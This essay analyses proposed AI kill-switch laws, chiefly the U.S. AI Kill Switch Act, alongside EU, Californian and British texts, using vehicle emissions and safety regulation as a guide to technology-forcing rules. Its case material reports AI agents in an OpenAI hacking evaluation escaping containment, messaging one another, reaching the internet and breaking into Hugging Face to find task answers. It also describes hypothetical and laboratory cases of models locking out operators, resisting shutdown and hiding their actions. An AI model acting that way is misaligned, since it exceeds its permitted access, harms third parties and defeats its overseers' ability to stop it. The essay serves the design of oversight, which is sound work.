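# Can AI Stop Rules Force New Technology? Lessons from Vehicle Emissions and Safety Law

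## What technology-forcing rules are and what AI stop rules ask

A technology-forcing rule is a law or regulation that requires something no company can yet supply, in the expectation that companies will invent it. The best-known examples come from American vehicle law of the 1960s and 1970s, when regulators demanded cleaner exhaust and better crash protection than any manufacturer then sold. Exhaust limits brought the catalytic converter into ordinary cars within a few years, but airbags took nearly two decades to become compulsory.

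Some legislators now want to make a comparable demand of AI companies. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies with the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced it in July 2026, after OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction, as the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reported. At the end of November, the bill was still in committee and Lieu was pressing for a vote before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Can such a law get companies to develop a reliable way to stop advanced AI, or will they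 produce documents and a shutdown button that fails when needed?

Sceptics have reason to doubt that a stop switch would work in an emergency. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with the emergency that supporters of the bill have in mind, in which an AI attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. A switch that depended on those passwords would be useless. But some kinds of stopping already work. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, and because the company could not verify nationality at scale, it shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The question of whether stop rules can force new technology therefore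 applies to the kinds of stopping that companies cannot yet do.

### Forcing and following

*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) describes a strategy in which a regulator mandates a standard "that cannot be met with existing technology", so that companies bear costs their products impose on other people. Even a very strict limit forces no invention if some firms can already meet it when it is set, although it may make the others catch up.

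A technology-following rule, by contrast, requires what the better companies can already do. California began with this kind of rule. The state set its first exhaust standards in December 1959, but no new car had to carry exhaust controls until the 1966 model year, according to Ate Up With Motor's *A Summary of Early U.S. Emissions Standards*. Regulators first had to certify two devices that met the limit at a reasonable cost, as Miller and Solomon (2009) explain in *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*. The state required two to avoid giving the first inventor a monopoly, but this gave an automaker with a working device good reason to keep quiet about it until two others had come forward.

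In March 1964 the major automakers said they could not meet the standard before 1967. Three months later regulators certified four devices, all from independent manufacturers, and the requirement took effect for the 1966 model year. By August the automakers had announced that their own engine modifications would be ready for that model year. They used none of the four certified devices, and many of the independents left the field. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the manufacturers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired from as early as 1953 to eliminate competition in developing pollution controls. The two sides settled that October, which left the charge unproved.

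Miller and Solomon, who worked for an association of northeastern state air regulators, regard technology-following as a dead end. That seems a little harsh, since California got cleaner cars a year sooner than the automakers had offered. The episode is better evidence that regulators lacked information. They learned what the automakers could build only after outsiders had built something, and the outsiders got no sales from it.

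Two federal statutes took up the idea of technology forcing. One was the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which allowed the government to set minimum safety standards for new cars if the standards were "practicable" and stated in objective terms. Manufacturers later argued that the standards could require only devices that were ready for installation. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972) because it would have prevented the regulator from ever requiring an improvement that manufacturers had not already chosen to make. The court added that the regulator could make companies divert more money into safety research but could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business.

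The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 went further, calling for cuts of 90 percent in cars' hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by 1975. Senator Edmund Muskie, who managed the Senate bill, said that industries might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Union Electric v. EPA*, wrote of the amendments' "technology-forcing character" and held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not reject a state's clean-air plan as infeasible. That case concerned sulfur dioxide from power plants and did not decide anything about cars, but it shows how far a legislature can go. Whoever drafts an AI stop rule has to choose between the two models, because a word like "practicable" gives every regulated company an argument to use in court.

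### Results and devices

Rules also differ in what they fix. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, distinguish performance standards, which set a result and let each firm find the cheapest way to reach it, from what are usually called design standards, which prescribe a particular technology. They point out that either kind can force invention, although people often assume that only performance standards do. A regulator can demand performance beyond what current technology can deliver, or require a device that engineers have not finished developing. Vehicle law has examples of both.

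| | Performance standard | Design standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology-following** | California's early exhaust limit, binding once regulators had certified two devices | The federal seat-belt standard of 1967 |
| **Technology-forcing** | The 90 percent cuts of the 1970 amendments | The federal proposal of 1969 to put airbags in all new cars |

The columns are less distinct in practice. By 1971 the airbag proposal had become a performance standard that limited the injury a test dummy could suffer in a crash and didn't mention any device. The manufacturers in the *Chrysler* case all said that only an airbag could meet it, and the Sixth Circuit found nothing in the record to contradict them. Lee and colleagues cite the general problem that regulators who derive a performance figure from a prototype have more or less chosen that prototype.

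*Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson 2016) explains that a performance standard consists of a criterion and a test procedure, and that the freedom it gives engineers depends on both. Johnson reports that in the early 1970s, European and Japanese engineers expected their governments to require catalysts specifically, whereas American engineers knew that the Environmental Protection Agency cared about measured emissions. If the measurement is poor, engineers are also free to choose designs that do well on it and badly otherwise.

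Design standards that name existing equipment give firms little reason to improve on it. They are easier to check than performance standards, though, and sometimes a regulator has no good way to measure the result. The literature on AI has a similar debate about technology-neutral rules, which target a harm whatever the technology, and technology-specific rules, which target a technical feature. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends technology-specific rules only where neutral ones are impractical, the risk is severe and traceable to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harm. Its example of a field that needs them is nuclear safety law, which has specific rules on materials and facilities. For stopping AI, a performance standard might read "every running copy must halt within ten minutes of an order". A design standard might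 require a particular cut-off circuit in the data centre, which would be simple to inspect but may be the wrong circuit.

### Why companies do not do it unasked

The usual economic argument for technology forcing starts from externalities. *Technology Policy for Energy and the Environment*, a chapter in a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research, defines an externality as an economically significant effect of an activity that falls at least partly on someone other than the party controlling the activity. Car exhaust is a standard example, since a whole city breathes the smog from trips that benefit only the drivers. Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers in 1970–71, wrote in a paper that Johnson quotes that a buyer "will not voluntarily pay extra for a car with emissions control". A manufacturer that spent money on cleaner exhaust would therefore have made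 its cars more expensive without attracting more buyers. A limit that binds every manufacturer at once removes this disadvantage of acting first.

The situation is similar for AI. The July 2026 incident caused damage at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models, which had no control over OpenAI's test. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers' voluntary commitments lack a "forcing function that overrides race dynamics", and that only a binding outside standard can withstand competitive pressure.

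The parallel with exhaust is imperfect, however. A car company lost nothing from the pollution its cars caused, but an AI developer that cannot switch off its own product has trouble on its own servers and with its own customers, so it has selfish reasons to build ordinary controls. Those reasons are not enough for rare, very large failures, where most of the loss would fall on strangers and might exceed what the developer could pay. If there is a case for a technology-forcing stop rule, it is for failures of that kind.

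### Compliance on paper

Paper compliance means meeting a rule's wording or its test without achieving its purpose. It takes three forms, and a drafter needs to distinguish them because each has a different remedy.

A company may satisfy a rule's wording without serving its purpose, and this could easily happen under the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and its definition of an incident excludes anything that occurs during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults). The breach that prompted the bill began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI might therefore have complied fully with the bill and owed no duty regarding that model. Better drafting would close these gaps in the bill's coverage.

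A product may also pass the official test and fail outside it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to override their nitrogen oxide controls except under the exact test conditions, a feature regulators call a defeat device. Johnson interprets this as a choice to put what the company thought its customers wanted ahead of the emission limits. The limit was already clear, so rewording it would not have helped; someone had to measure the cars' emissions on the road.

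The remaining form of rule requires a document rather than a result. ArcaMax described a federal bill, drafted in June 2026, that would require large AI developers to publish frameworks explaining, among other things, how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight. A developer could write an excellent framework and still have no means of stopping such a model. Publication lets outsiders criticise the plan, but it also fulfils the developer's duty, whether or not the plan works. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends that any federal scheme include a mechanism for confirming that standards are effective and that developers follow them. It proposes that the government do the checking at first, because no independent market for it exists yet.

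### What an AI stop rule asks

A *model* is a program that acquires its abilities through training on large amounts of data, and its *weights* are the numbers that the training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weight files and enough suitable computers can run the model. Running a model is called *inference*. An *agent* is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, which let it carry out a task over many steps. In *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, published by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu describes the move to agents as a change from "AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions". The *developer* trains the model, and the *operator* runs it or builds it into a service. Often one company does both.

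An AI stop rule is a legal duty to be able to halt, suspend or restrict an AI system. Each specific action it may require, such as ending user access or halting every running copy, is a stop function. The sponsors' summary of one such bill, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a "technical capability" to throttle, suspend or shut down. The bill sets no test for determining in advance whether a company has that capability.

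Some of these functions are much harder to carry out than others. A company can stop the copies of a model running on its own servers by ending inference there, but this does not delete the weights or affect copies of them on other people's machines. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticize lawmakers for leaving it "dangerously unclear" who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

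A drafter must first decide what the switch shuts off. If companies already have the stop function, a technology-following rule is enough. Technology-forcing rules are for functions they lack. For those, the drafter must judge whether the technology can arrive in time and then write the requirement as a result that someone can test, because a deadline or fine attached to a vague duty will not prompt much spending on research. The next step is to set the date and the penalties. The drafter must then look for ways companies could comply only on paper, check that the required stop works reliably and that people will leave it switched on, and allow for the differences between AI and cars. Drafters will have to revisit some of this work, since a stop rule that nobody could revise would have to be right about all of these matters on the day it passed. The National Research Council's *State and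 Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) describes vehicle standards and control technology as having developed in "interactive steps".

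## Sort the stop functions: which exist and which would have to be invented

The phrase "able to shut down" covers at least five stop functions. AI companies perform some of them every day, but at least one has yet to be invented. If a law uses that single phrase to require them all, companies will show regulators the easy ones as evidence of compliance and won't do the research needed to develop the missing ones.

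### Five stop functions

The easiest stop function is ending a user's access. A company that offers a model through its own website or an API can close a user's account or cancel the key that gives a customer's software access. Companies routinely do this to customers who break their terms of service. They can also cut off everyone at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it could not single out the foreign nationals covered by a Commerce Department order. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, one of the two models involved. Anthropic restored access later that month, after the department lifted the controls.

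The blunt form of this function therefore exists, but the selective form was missing when the government wanted it. A developer can cut off an account it has identified, but has much more trouble cutting off a category of person or a banned customer who returns under another name. Some of what it lacks is ordinary identity checking, which banks already do, so a rule requiring it would cost developers money but wouldn't require much invention.

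The next function is stopping inference on the developer's own servers. A model does nothing unless a computer is running it, and developers start and stop models all the time, for instance when they replace one version with another. But a developer may not have a complete list of the copies it is running. Besides the copies that serve customers, a large company runs copies for its own staff, in experiments and in safety tests. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used a model that OpenAI had not yet released, so a switch connected only to the public product would not have stopped it. Many developers also rent computers from cloud companies and control them through management software. If the AI can get into that software, it can reach the switch. A good inventory and a separate set of controls would deal with most of these engineering problems.

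Agents are harder to stop because they work on other companies' systems. Stopping inference prevents an agent from making new decisions but doesn't halt what it has already started. Suppose a retailer uses an agent built on another company's model, and the agent has rented cloud machines, started a program that rewrites the customer database and scheduled a payment for midnight. If the developer stops the model at ten o'clock, the program keeps running and the payment still goes out. If the retailer has arranged a rival's model as a backup for outages, its software might even switch to that model and continue the task. The developer can stop the model, the retailer can end the program and cancel the agent's passwords, and the cloud company can turn off the machines. None of them can do all of this alone, and they have no shared channel for relaying a stop order.

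Such a channel would first require knowing who is responsible for each agent. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer saying of the agents on American networks that "nobody can see them or verify who built them". Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for tracking agents, verifying their builders and operators, and letting people revoke their access. As a sponsor of the bill, Gottheimer has reason to overstate the gap, and companies can keep records of the agents they deploy. But separate company records don't provide a stop signal that works across all agents.

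Stopping an agent quickly can also be a problem, because one that freezes halfway through changing a database may do more damage than one that finishes or reverses the change. Engineers can define a safe stopping point for a routine task such as a payment. There doesn't seem to be a general method for doing this when an agent has an open-ended assignment and a dozen tools, and this part of the function most resembles research.

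Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief takes them, the developer's own switch has no effect on those copies. Whoever holds a copy can stop it, but nobody can stop all of them. A developer could make the published software contact a server for permission before it runs, but the weights are only numbers, and a competent programmer can load them into software that lacks this check. A stop function that worked against the holder's wishes would probably have to be in the chips that run the model. Chipmakers would then have to invent it, so a rule addressed only to AI developers would put pressure on the wrong companies.

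Governments have a partial substitute. The largest models need many specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres, and the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer or turn off the power without the developer's help. That would stop a stolen copy in a building the authorities had identified and could legally reach, but not a copy abroad or a model small enough to run on a few machines in an office.

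The fifth function is stopping a system that resists. Unlike the others, it concerns how an AI behaves rather than where it runs, so resistance can make any of the other stops harder. An operator's command may work on a model that does nothing to prevent it and fail on one that has changed the passwords, started another copy elsewhere or hidden what it is doing. Some models have obstructed shutdown in laboratory tests. Bill Gates, whom Giella also quotes, thinks the discussion shows how little some people understand the technology. He says AI systems cannot yet take over computers by themselves and keep people from shutting them down, and he would have lawmakers require monitoring instead.

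Gates is probably right about a model that runs only on its developer's machines, since staff who notice a problem can cut the power. But the remark is weaker as an argument against a technology-forcing rule, because such a rule is meant to get technology invented before people need it. Developers lack a way to show in advance that a stop will work against a system that anticipates it. Monitoring would help, because somebody has to notice the problem first, but it would not settle what happens when they try to stop the system.

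### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and give most of the work to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that protects computer networks. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 30. Lieu, whom House Democrats had by then elected caucus chair, wants it passed in the lame-duck session, between the election and the end of this Congress in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In September the Senate blocked a counterpart, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would also have required developers to install a means of shutting down their systems.

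The July 13 version of the U.S. House bill, published by Lieu's office, applies to an AI system only if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers it to third parties, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test doesn't make clear whether "such technology" means a particular model or all of a company's AI products. If it means a particular model, a company's newest model, often the one that people worry about most, has no revenue from the previous year. Counting all the company's AI products together avoids this problem. Companies that give their weights away might also earn little from them directly. CISA would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year, considering, among other factors, how a company makes its weights available. So the release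 of weights would affect which companies fall under the rule, although the bill doesn't mention released copies among the things a company must be able to stop.

CISA would have to require each covered company to maintain a technical capability to do four things:

1. stop inference of its covered technology
2. terminate user access to it
3. suspend access for an account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as a risk
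4. shut the technology down

Companies can already stop inference on machines they control and terminate access. The suspension clause could require new technology because it covers a "use pattern". A hacker could spread an attack over hundreds of accounts so that each request looks harmless, and a company would have to recognise the pattern across all of them before suspending anything. Since the Secretary may identify the pattern, the government could name one that the company has no means of detecting. Anthropic was in roughly this position in June, when it had an order about a category of users but could not tell who belonged to it.

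"Shut down such technology" is the hardest clause to interpret, because the bill never defines it. Courts usually try to read each item in a statutory list as adding something, so shutting down ought to mean more than stopping inference and ending access. It can hardly mean erasing the model, because a company that receives an emergency order has to preserve the weights. It might mean halting agents' unfinished tasks, since the bill's definition of an AI system includes software and tools that operate autonomously by using AI. It might conceivably mean halting every copy anywhere, which is impossible for a company that has published its weights. Or it might mean only stopping inference and ending access together, which is the reading a company's lawyers would certainly prefer.

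The bill mentions resistance only in its definitions. A "covered incident" includes interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, and an AI's concealment of its actions from a shutdown mechanism. A company must report such an incident within 15 days of learning of it, and the Secretary may then issue an emergency order. The list of capabilities does not require the stop to work during such interference. A company could therefore maintain all four capabilities with controls designed for a model that obeys, and then have to report an incident when the model resists shutdown.

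The bill also lists milder measures that CISA must consider requiring, though it could adopt none of them. They include slowing inference, cutting a system's share of computing power, disabling or restricting one of its capabilities, and moving an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would have to consider the risk that a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. Slowing a system is easy. Disabling a capability is easy if it means disconnecting a tool such as a web browser, but much harder if it means making a model unable to write attack code while it can still write other software. A hospital or bank can move to a backup only if it has one, and the bill imposes no duty on hospitals or banks unless they meet its thresholds as suppliers of AI.

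The timetable makes an ambitious first rule unlikely. CISA's binding rule would be due 90 days after enactment, while its voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems would be due after 180. CISA could therefore require a capability three months before publishing guidance on how to provide it. It could publish the standards early, but 90 days is very little time even to consult companies about what they already do, so the first rule would probably describe existing practice. CISA would have to issue the rule again "annually thereafter", so it could start with functions that exist and add harder ones later.

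The bill requires verification only after an emergency order. The Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred and orders the company to act. Once the company has complied and confirmed this, the Secretary must verify it by audit, telemetry (data that the system reports about its own operation), on-site inspection or other forensic review. This is a serious check on whether the company stopped the system, but the bill does not require anyone to test the company's ability to do so before an order. The Secretary could order a test under the bill's general power to investigate, and CISA could write a drill into its rule, but neither has to. A company might therefore operate its switch under official scrutiny for the first time during an emergency.

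The clause on minor faults makes this worse. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery, the bill does not count it as a violation. That is sensible for a fault in a reporting system, but the clause covers the entire section, including emergency orders, and a broken shutdown switch is also a technical defect. On a literal reading, a company could fail to carry out a shutdown order because its switch was broken, repair the switch three weeks later and have violated nothing. A court might well reject that reading. Even so, the 30 days run from discovery, and a company that never tests its switch is unlikely to find the defect and start that period.

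### Three other texts

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to enable the people overseeing it to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in infrastructure. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate" and concerns the particular system an employer or bank is using. It does not require the developer of the underlying model to stop every copy. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do not require a stop button, although the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw such a model.

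This duty is not yet in force. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* dates that regulation to July 24, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duty will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives Europe's standardisation committee time to publish technical standards. A company that follows those standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. The standards are thus meant to come before the binding duty, the reverse of the order in H.R. 9917. This order is typical of a technology-following rule, because a committee of experts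 can only write down methods that somebody has already worked out.

A program that ranks job applicants is simple to halt safely, because the employer can go back to reading applications. Safely halting an agent in the middle of a long task is the unsolved problem described above. The same sentence of the Act could therefore be easy to satisfy in 2027 for most products and very hard for a few, unless companies use the word "proportionate" to avoid complying in the hard cases.

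California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, specified more carefully which copies a developer had to be able to stop. Before starting to train a very large model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which the bill defined as ending the training of the model and the operation of the model and its derivatives, where the developer controlled them. Companies that publish their weights would therefore have had no duty to stop copies they no longer controlled, and the bill would not have forced them to invent a way to do so. Because it included training, SB 1047 covered models that were not yet on sale, which H.R. 9917 leaves out. It would also have required the owners of large computing clusters to be able to cut off the machines that a customer was using to train or run a model.

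Members of the British Parliament have tried to make that kind of cut-off the main instrument. In June 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with supporters from several parties. The clause would allow ministers to acquire "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems they run, when an AI-related security failure poses a catastrophic risk (UK Parliament, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The Commons debated it on June 16 as one of many proposals (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The bill then went to the House of Lords, where Lord Clement-Jones proposed a broader version of the clause in August.

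The British text includes duties for operators that the American one lacks. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), regulations under the Lords version would have to require data-centre operators to install the equipment needed to obey an order, provide a secure channel for receiving it and hold "regular emergency exercises". After a shutdown, operators would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before they could resume. Sobel's version placed these duties on data-centre operators alone, and Clement-Jones extended them to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale. None of these duties requires new technology, since an operator can already turn off a data centre. But the exercises would test whether the order arrives and the switch works before anyone depends on them.

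The government rejected the idea in September. It argued, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available or somebody developed it elsewhere. This is a fair point about released weights and foreign servers, but it is less persuasive about an AI attacking British networks from a British data centre, which the amendment plainly covers. The argument is also much weaker in the United States, where the companies subject to H.R. 9917 do much of their work.

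In October the government tabled an amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Smith is right, Britain may be able to test AI systems but not order a shutdown, while H.R. 9917 would let the United States order a shutdown without requiring a test.

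### Which clauses would force anything

| Clause | Effect on technology | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917: stop inference, terminate access | Follows | Developers do both on systems they control |
| H.R. 9917: suspend a "use pattern" | Could force | The Secretary may name a pattern that nobody can yet detect |
| H.R. 9917: shut down | Too vague to tell | The bill has no definition of the term |
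| H.R. 9917: restrict a capability, move users to a backup | Too vague to tell | CISA only has to consider these measures |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e): halt in a safe state | Follows for most products, could force for agents | Complex tasks may have no known safe stopping point |
| SB 1047: full shutdown | Follows | It covered only what the developer controlled |
| UK amendment: equipment, channel, exercises | Follows | Data-centre operators can already cut power and access |

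None of these texts clearly requires anyone to halt released or stolen copies, and none specifies that a stop must work against resistance. The wording in H.R. 9917 that would do the most to force new technology is about detecting patterns of use. That ability is useful, but it is far removed from the emergency the bill's sponsors describe.

The vague clauses could still become technology-forcing ones. CISA could define "shut down" to include ending every task an agent has under way and cancelling its credentials within a fixed time. Companies would then have to build a stop signal that works across several firms' systems. They would have a good argument in court that Congress never told them to control machines belonging to somebody else. The regulator won a similar dispute about airbags in *Chrysler*, but the statute there gave it a power to set safety standards that the Sixth Circuit could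 read as including devices not yet ready for sale. H.R. 9917 requires companies to "maintain" a capability, which is harder to read as requiring one that nobody has yet.

A drafter who wants the harder functions should therefore name them in the statute and assign each duty to a party that can carry it out. For agents, those parties are the operator and the cloud company as well as the developer. For released weights, the party is probably the chipmaker, and the duty could cover only chips not yet sold, because a new lock would not affect chips already in use.

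## Judge whether the missing technology can arrive in time

A law that requires a stop function nobody can yet provide depends on a prediction that companies will be able to provide it by the compliance deadline. If that prediction is badly wrong, the regulator has to suspend the rule or accept compliance that exists only on paper. The best guide to making such a prediction is *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981), a case about diesel soot decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to national regulations.

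### What the court asked of the regulator

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set two limits for diesel cars: 0.60 grams of soot per mile from the 1982 model year and 0.20 grams from 1985. Cars certified in 1979 ranged from 0.23 grams for a Volkswagen Rabbit to 0.84 for an Oldsmobile. The carmakers accepted the first limit but fought the second, which required an experimental device called a trap-oxidizer that catches soot in a filter and periodically burns it off so the filter keeps working.

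The burning tended to destroy the filter. The most durable one the EPA knew of had survived 12,800 miles in an Opel, on a schedule with no hills, no hard acceleration and no speeds above 45 miles an hour. The law defined a car's useful life as 50,000 miles.

General Motors argued that nobody could set a date for a device with so many unknowns. The environmental group that brought the case thought the EPA too lenient and wanted the limit a year earlier. The court upheld the 1985 date. Its judges accepted that there is "no known scientific technique" for calculating when engineers will solve a design problem, and that a demand for certainty would confine the agency to technology that already existed. They asked the EPA to do three things instead:

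1. answer any theoretical objections to the method
2. identify the major steps still needed to refine the device
3. give plausible reasons for thinking that manufacturers could finish each step in time

Nobody had a theoretical objection to the trap-oxidizer. General Motors and the EPA agreed that it needed a durable filter, a way to burn the soot and an automatic control to start the burning. The last two looked manageable because General Motors had already built a prototype with a microprocessor that did both. EPA staff had once burned a hole through their own trap, but the judges did not think this proved the heat was uncontrollable.

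Durability was the hard step. The EPA pointed out that several materials filtered well when new, and that serious research had begun only recently and had progressed quickly over the previous eighteen months. General Motors itself had written of a "possibility of 1985 model year production". The EPA allowed two to two and a half years to finish the design and another two to two and a half to prepare for production. It thought 1984 was likely but chose 1985 to leave some margin.

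Judge Robb, who dissented on this point, accepted the three-part test but did not think the EPA had passed it. General Motors had worked on soot control since 1974 and tried materials from at least 16 suppliers, and the best had lasted a quarter of the required distance. Robb wrote that "pious hope and speculation" could not replace evidence. This seems a fair criticism of the EPA's reasoning on durability, because fast progress in the first eighteen months of a project is only weak evidence that a material can be made to last the other three-quarters of the distance.

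The majority was lenient partly because the EPA could easily correct a mistake by relaxing the limit before manufacturers committed themselves to production. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, the same court had been much stricter because a late change would have hurt the companies that had done most to comply. The judges also saw that some shortfalls would be easier to accommodate than others. If the traps lasted but caught only 55 percent of the soot, the EPA could keep the rule with a small change to the limit, but if they wore out, it would have to rewrite the rule for all but the smallest diesels.

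The same distinction applies to AI. A regulator can easily extend a ten-minute limit for halting a model to an hour, but adjusting a number won't fix a stop that misses some of the model's copies. A drafter should therefore look hardest at the steps where partial success would be worth little.

The statute's wording also helped. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to allow the period it found necessary "to permit the development and application of the requisite technology", so the judges knew that Congress wanted forecasts. A stop rule meant to force technology should contain similar wording.

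### How two such predictions turned out

The trap-oxidizer was not ready on time, and in 1984 the EPA postponed the 0.20 limit by two model years, to 1987. Mercedes-Benz began selling cars with traps in California in the 1985 model year, and Polz (1987), of the company's American subsidiary, commented in a letter on a Californian programme to test diesel cars that had them. But the traps gave trouble in use, and the company later replaced many at its own expense.

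Such devices became common on diesels only much later. At the end of 2000, the EPA adopted new standards for trucks and buses that it expected to bring the first widespread use of exhaust controls on diesel engines. The same rule took sulfur out of diesel fuel, a step the agency called necessary for the new equipment.

So engineers could build the device, as the majority said, but Robb was right about the date. In 1980 the EPA's list of remaining steps covered only the device, but the equipment that eventually spread also needed a fuel change that only oil refiners could make. Perhaps the more useful lesson is that a drafter should write down who has to carry out each step, as well as what the step is.

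California's zero-emission vehicle mandate of 1990 involved a bolder forecast. The state's Air Resources Board required that 2 percent of the cars the largest carmakers sold there in 1998 have no exhaust emissions, rising to 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. In practice this meant battery cars, and no company had a battery that would give an ordinary car a decent range at an affordable price. The board could easily see that a better battery was needed, but it had much less reason to think that anyone would develop one by 1998.

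In 1996, after a panel of battery experts advised that better batteries would not be ready, the board dropped the quotas for the years before 2003. In return, the carmakers agreed to put a few thousand demonstration cars on the road. Later amendments let hybrids and very clean gasoline cars count towards much of the remaining quotas.

Electric cars began to sell in large numbers in the 2010s, using lithium-ion batteries that electronics companies had first brought to market for portable devices. The mandate probably helped sustain electric-car research in the meantime, as its supporters say, and Tesla earned badly needed money by selling compliance credits to other carmakers. But the decisive invention came from an industry that the rule did not cover, well over a decade after the board had hoped for it.

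A rule like this one can be worth having to support research. But it would be a poor way to ensure that a stop function is ready by a particular year, and a stop function can't help in an emergency that happens before it is ready.

### Stopping every copy on the developer's own servers

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of how quickly a leading developer can stop its own models. OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking tasks, with some safeguards switched off. Agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, mostly to look for answers to the tasks.

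Warnings had begun by late May, when an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a run of the hacking evaluation. The people on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity overloaded an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted the evaluations on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

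Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. It had already called the FBI, and its analysts counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them.

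The stopping then went in stages, which OpenAI sets out in its technical report:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 19–20 | Stopped the active runs of the evaluation and then blocked it from running at all |
| July 23 | Staff reported that they had shut down all work using the main model's family |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and inference of the main model and of models derived from it |
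| July 29 | Shut down one more, little-used version from the same family, which staff had found since |

Nothing in this sequence suggests that OpenAI had trouble halting a copy once somebody had decided to and knew where it was. The decision came 22 days after the first monitoring alert, and reaching the last known copy took ten more. The first delay seems to strengthen Bill Gates's argument that lawmakers should require monitoring, while the second is a record-keeping problem.

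This function passes the court's test comfortably. There is no theoretical objection to a developer stopping programs on computers it controls. The remaining steps are to set up the inventory and separate controls recommended in section 2, and to give the person on call authority to use them. Large companies already keep inventories of their machines and software. A regulator could reasonably expect developers to complete these steps within a year or two.

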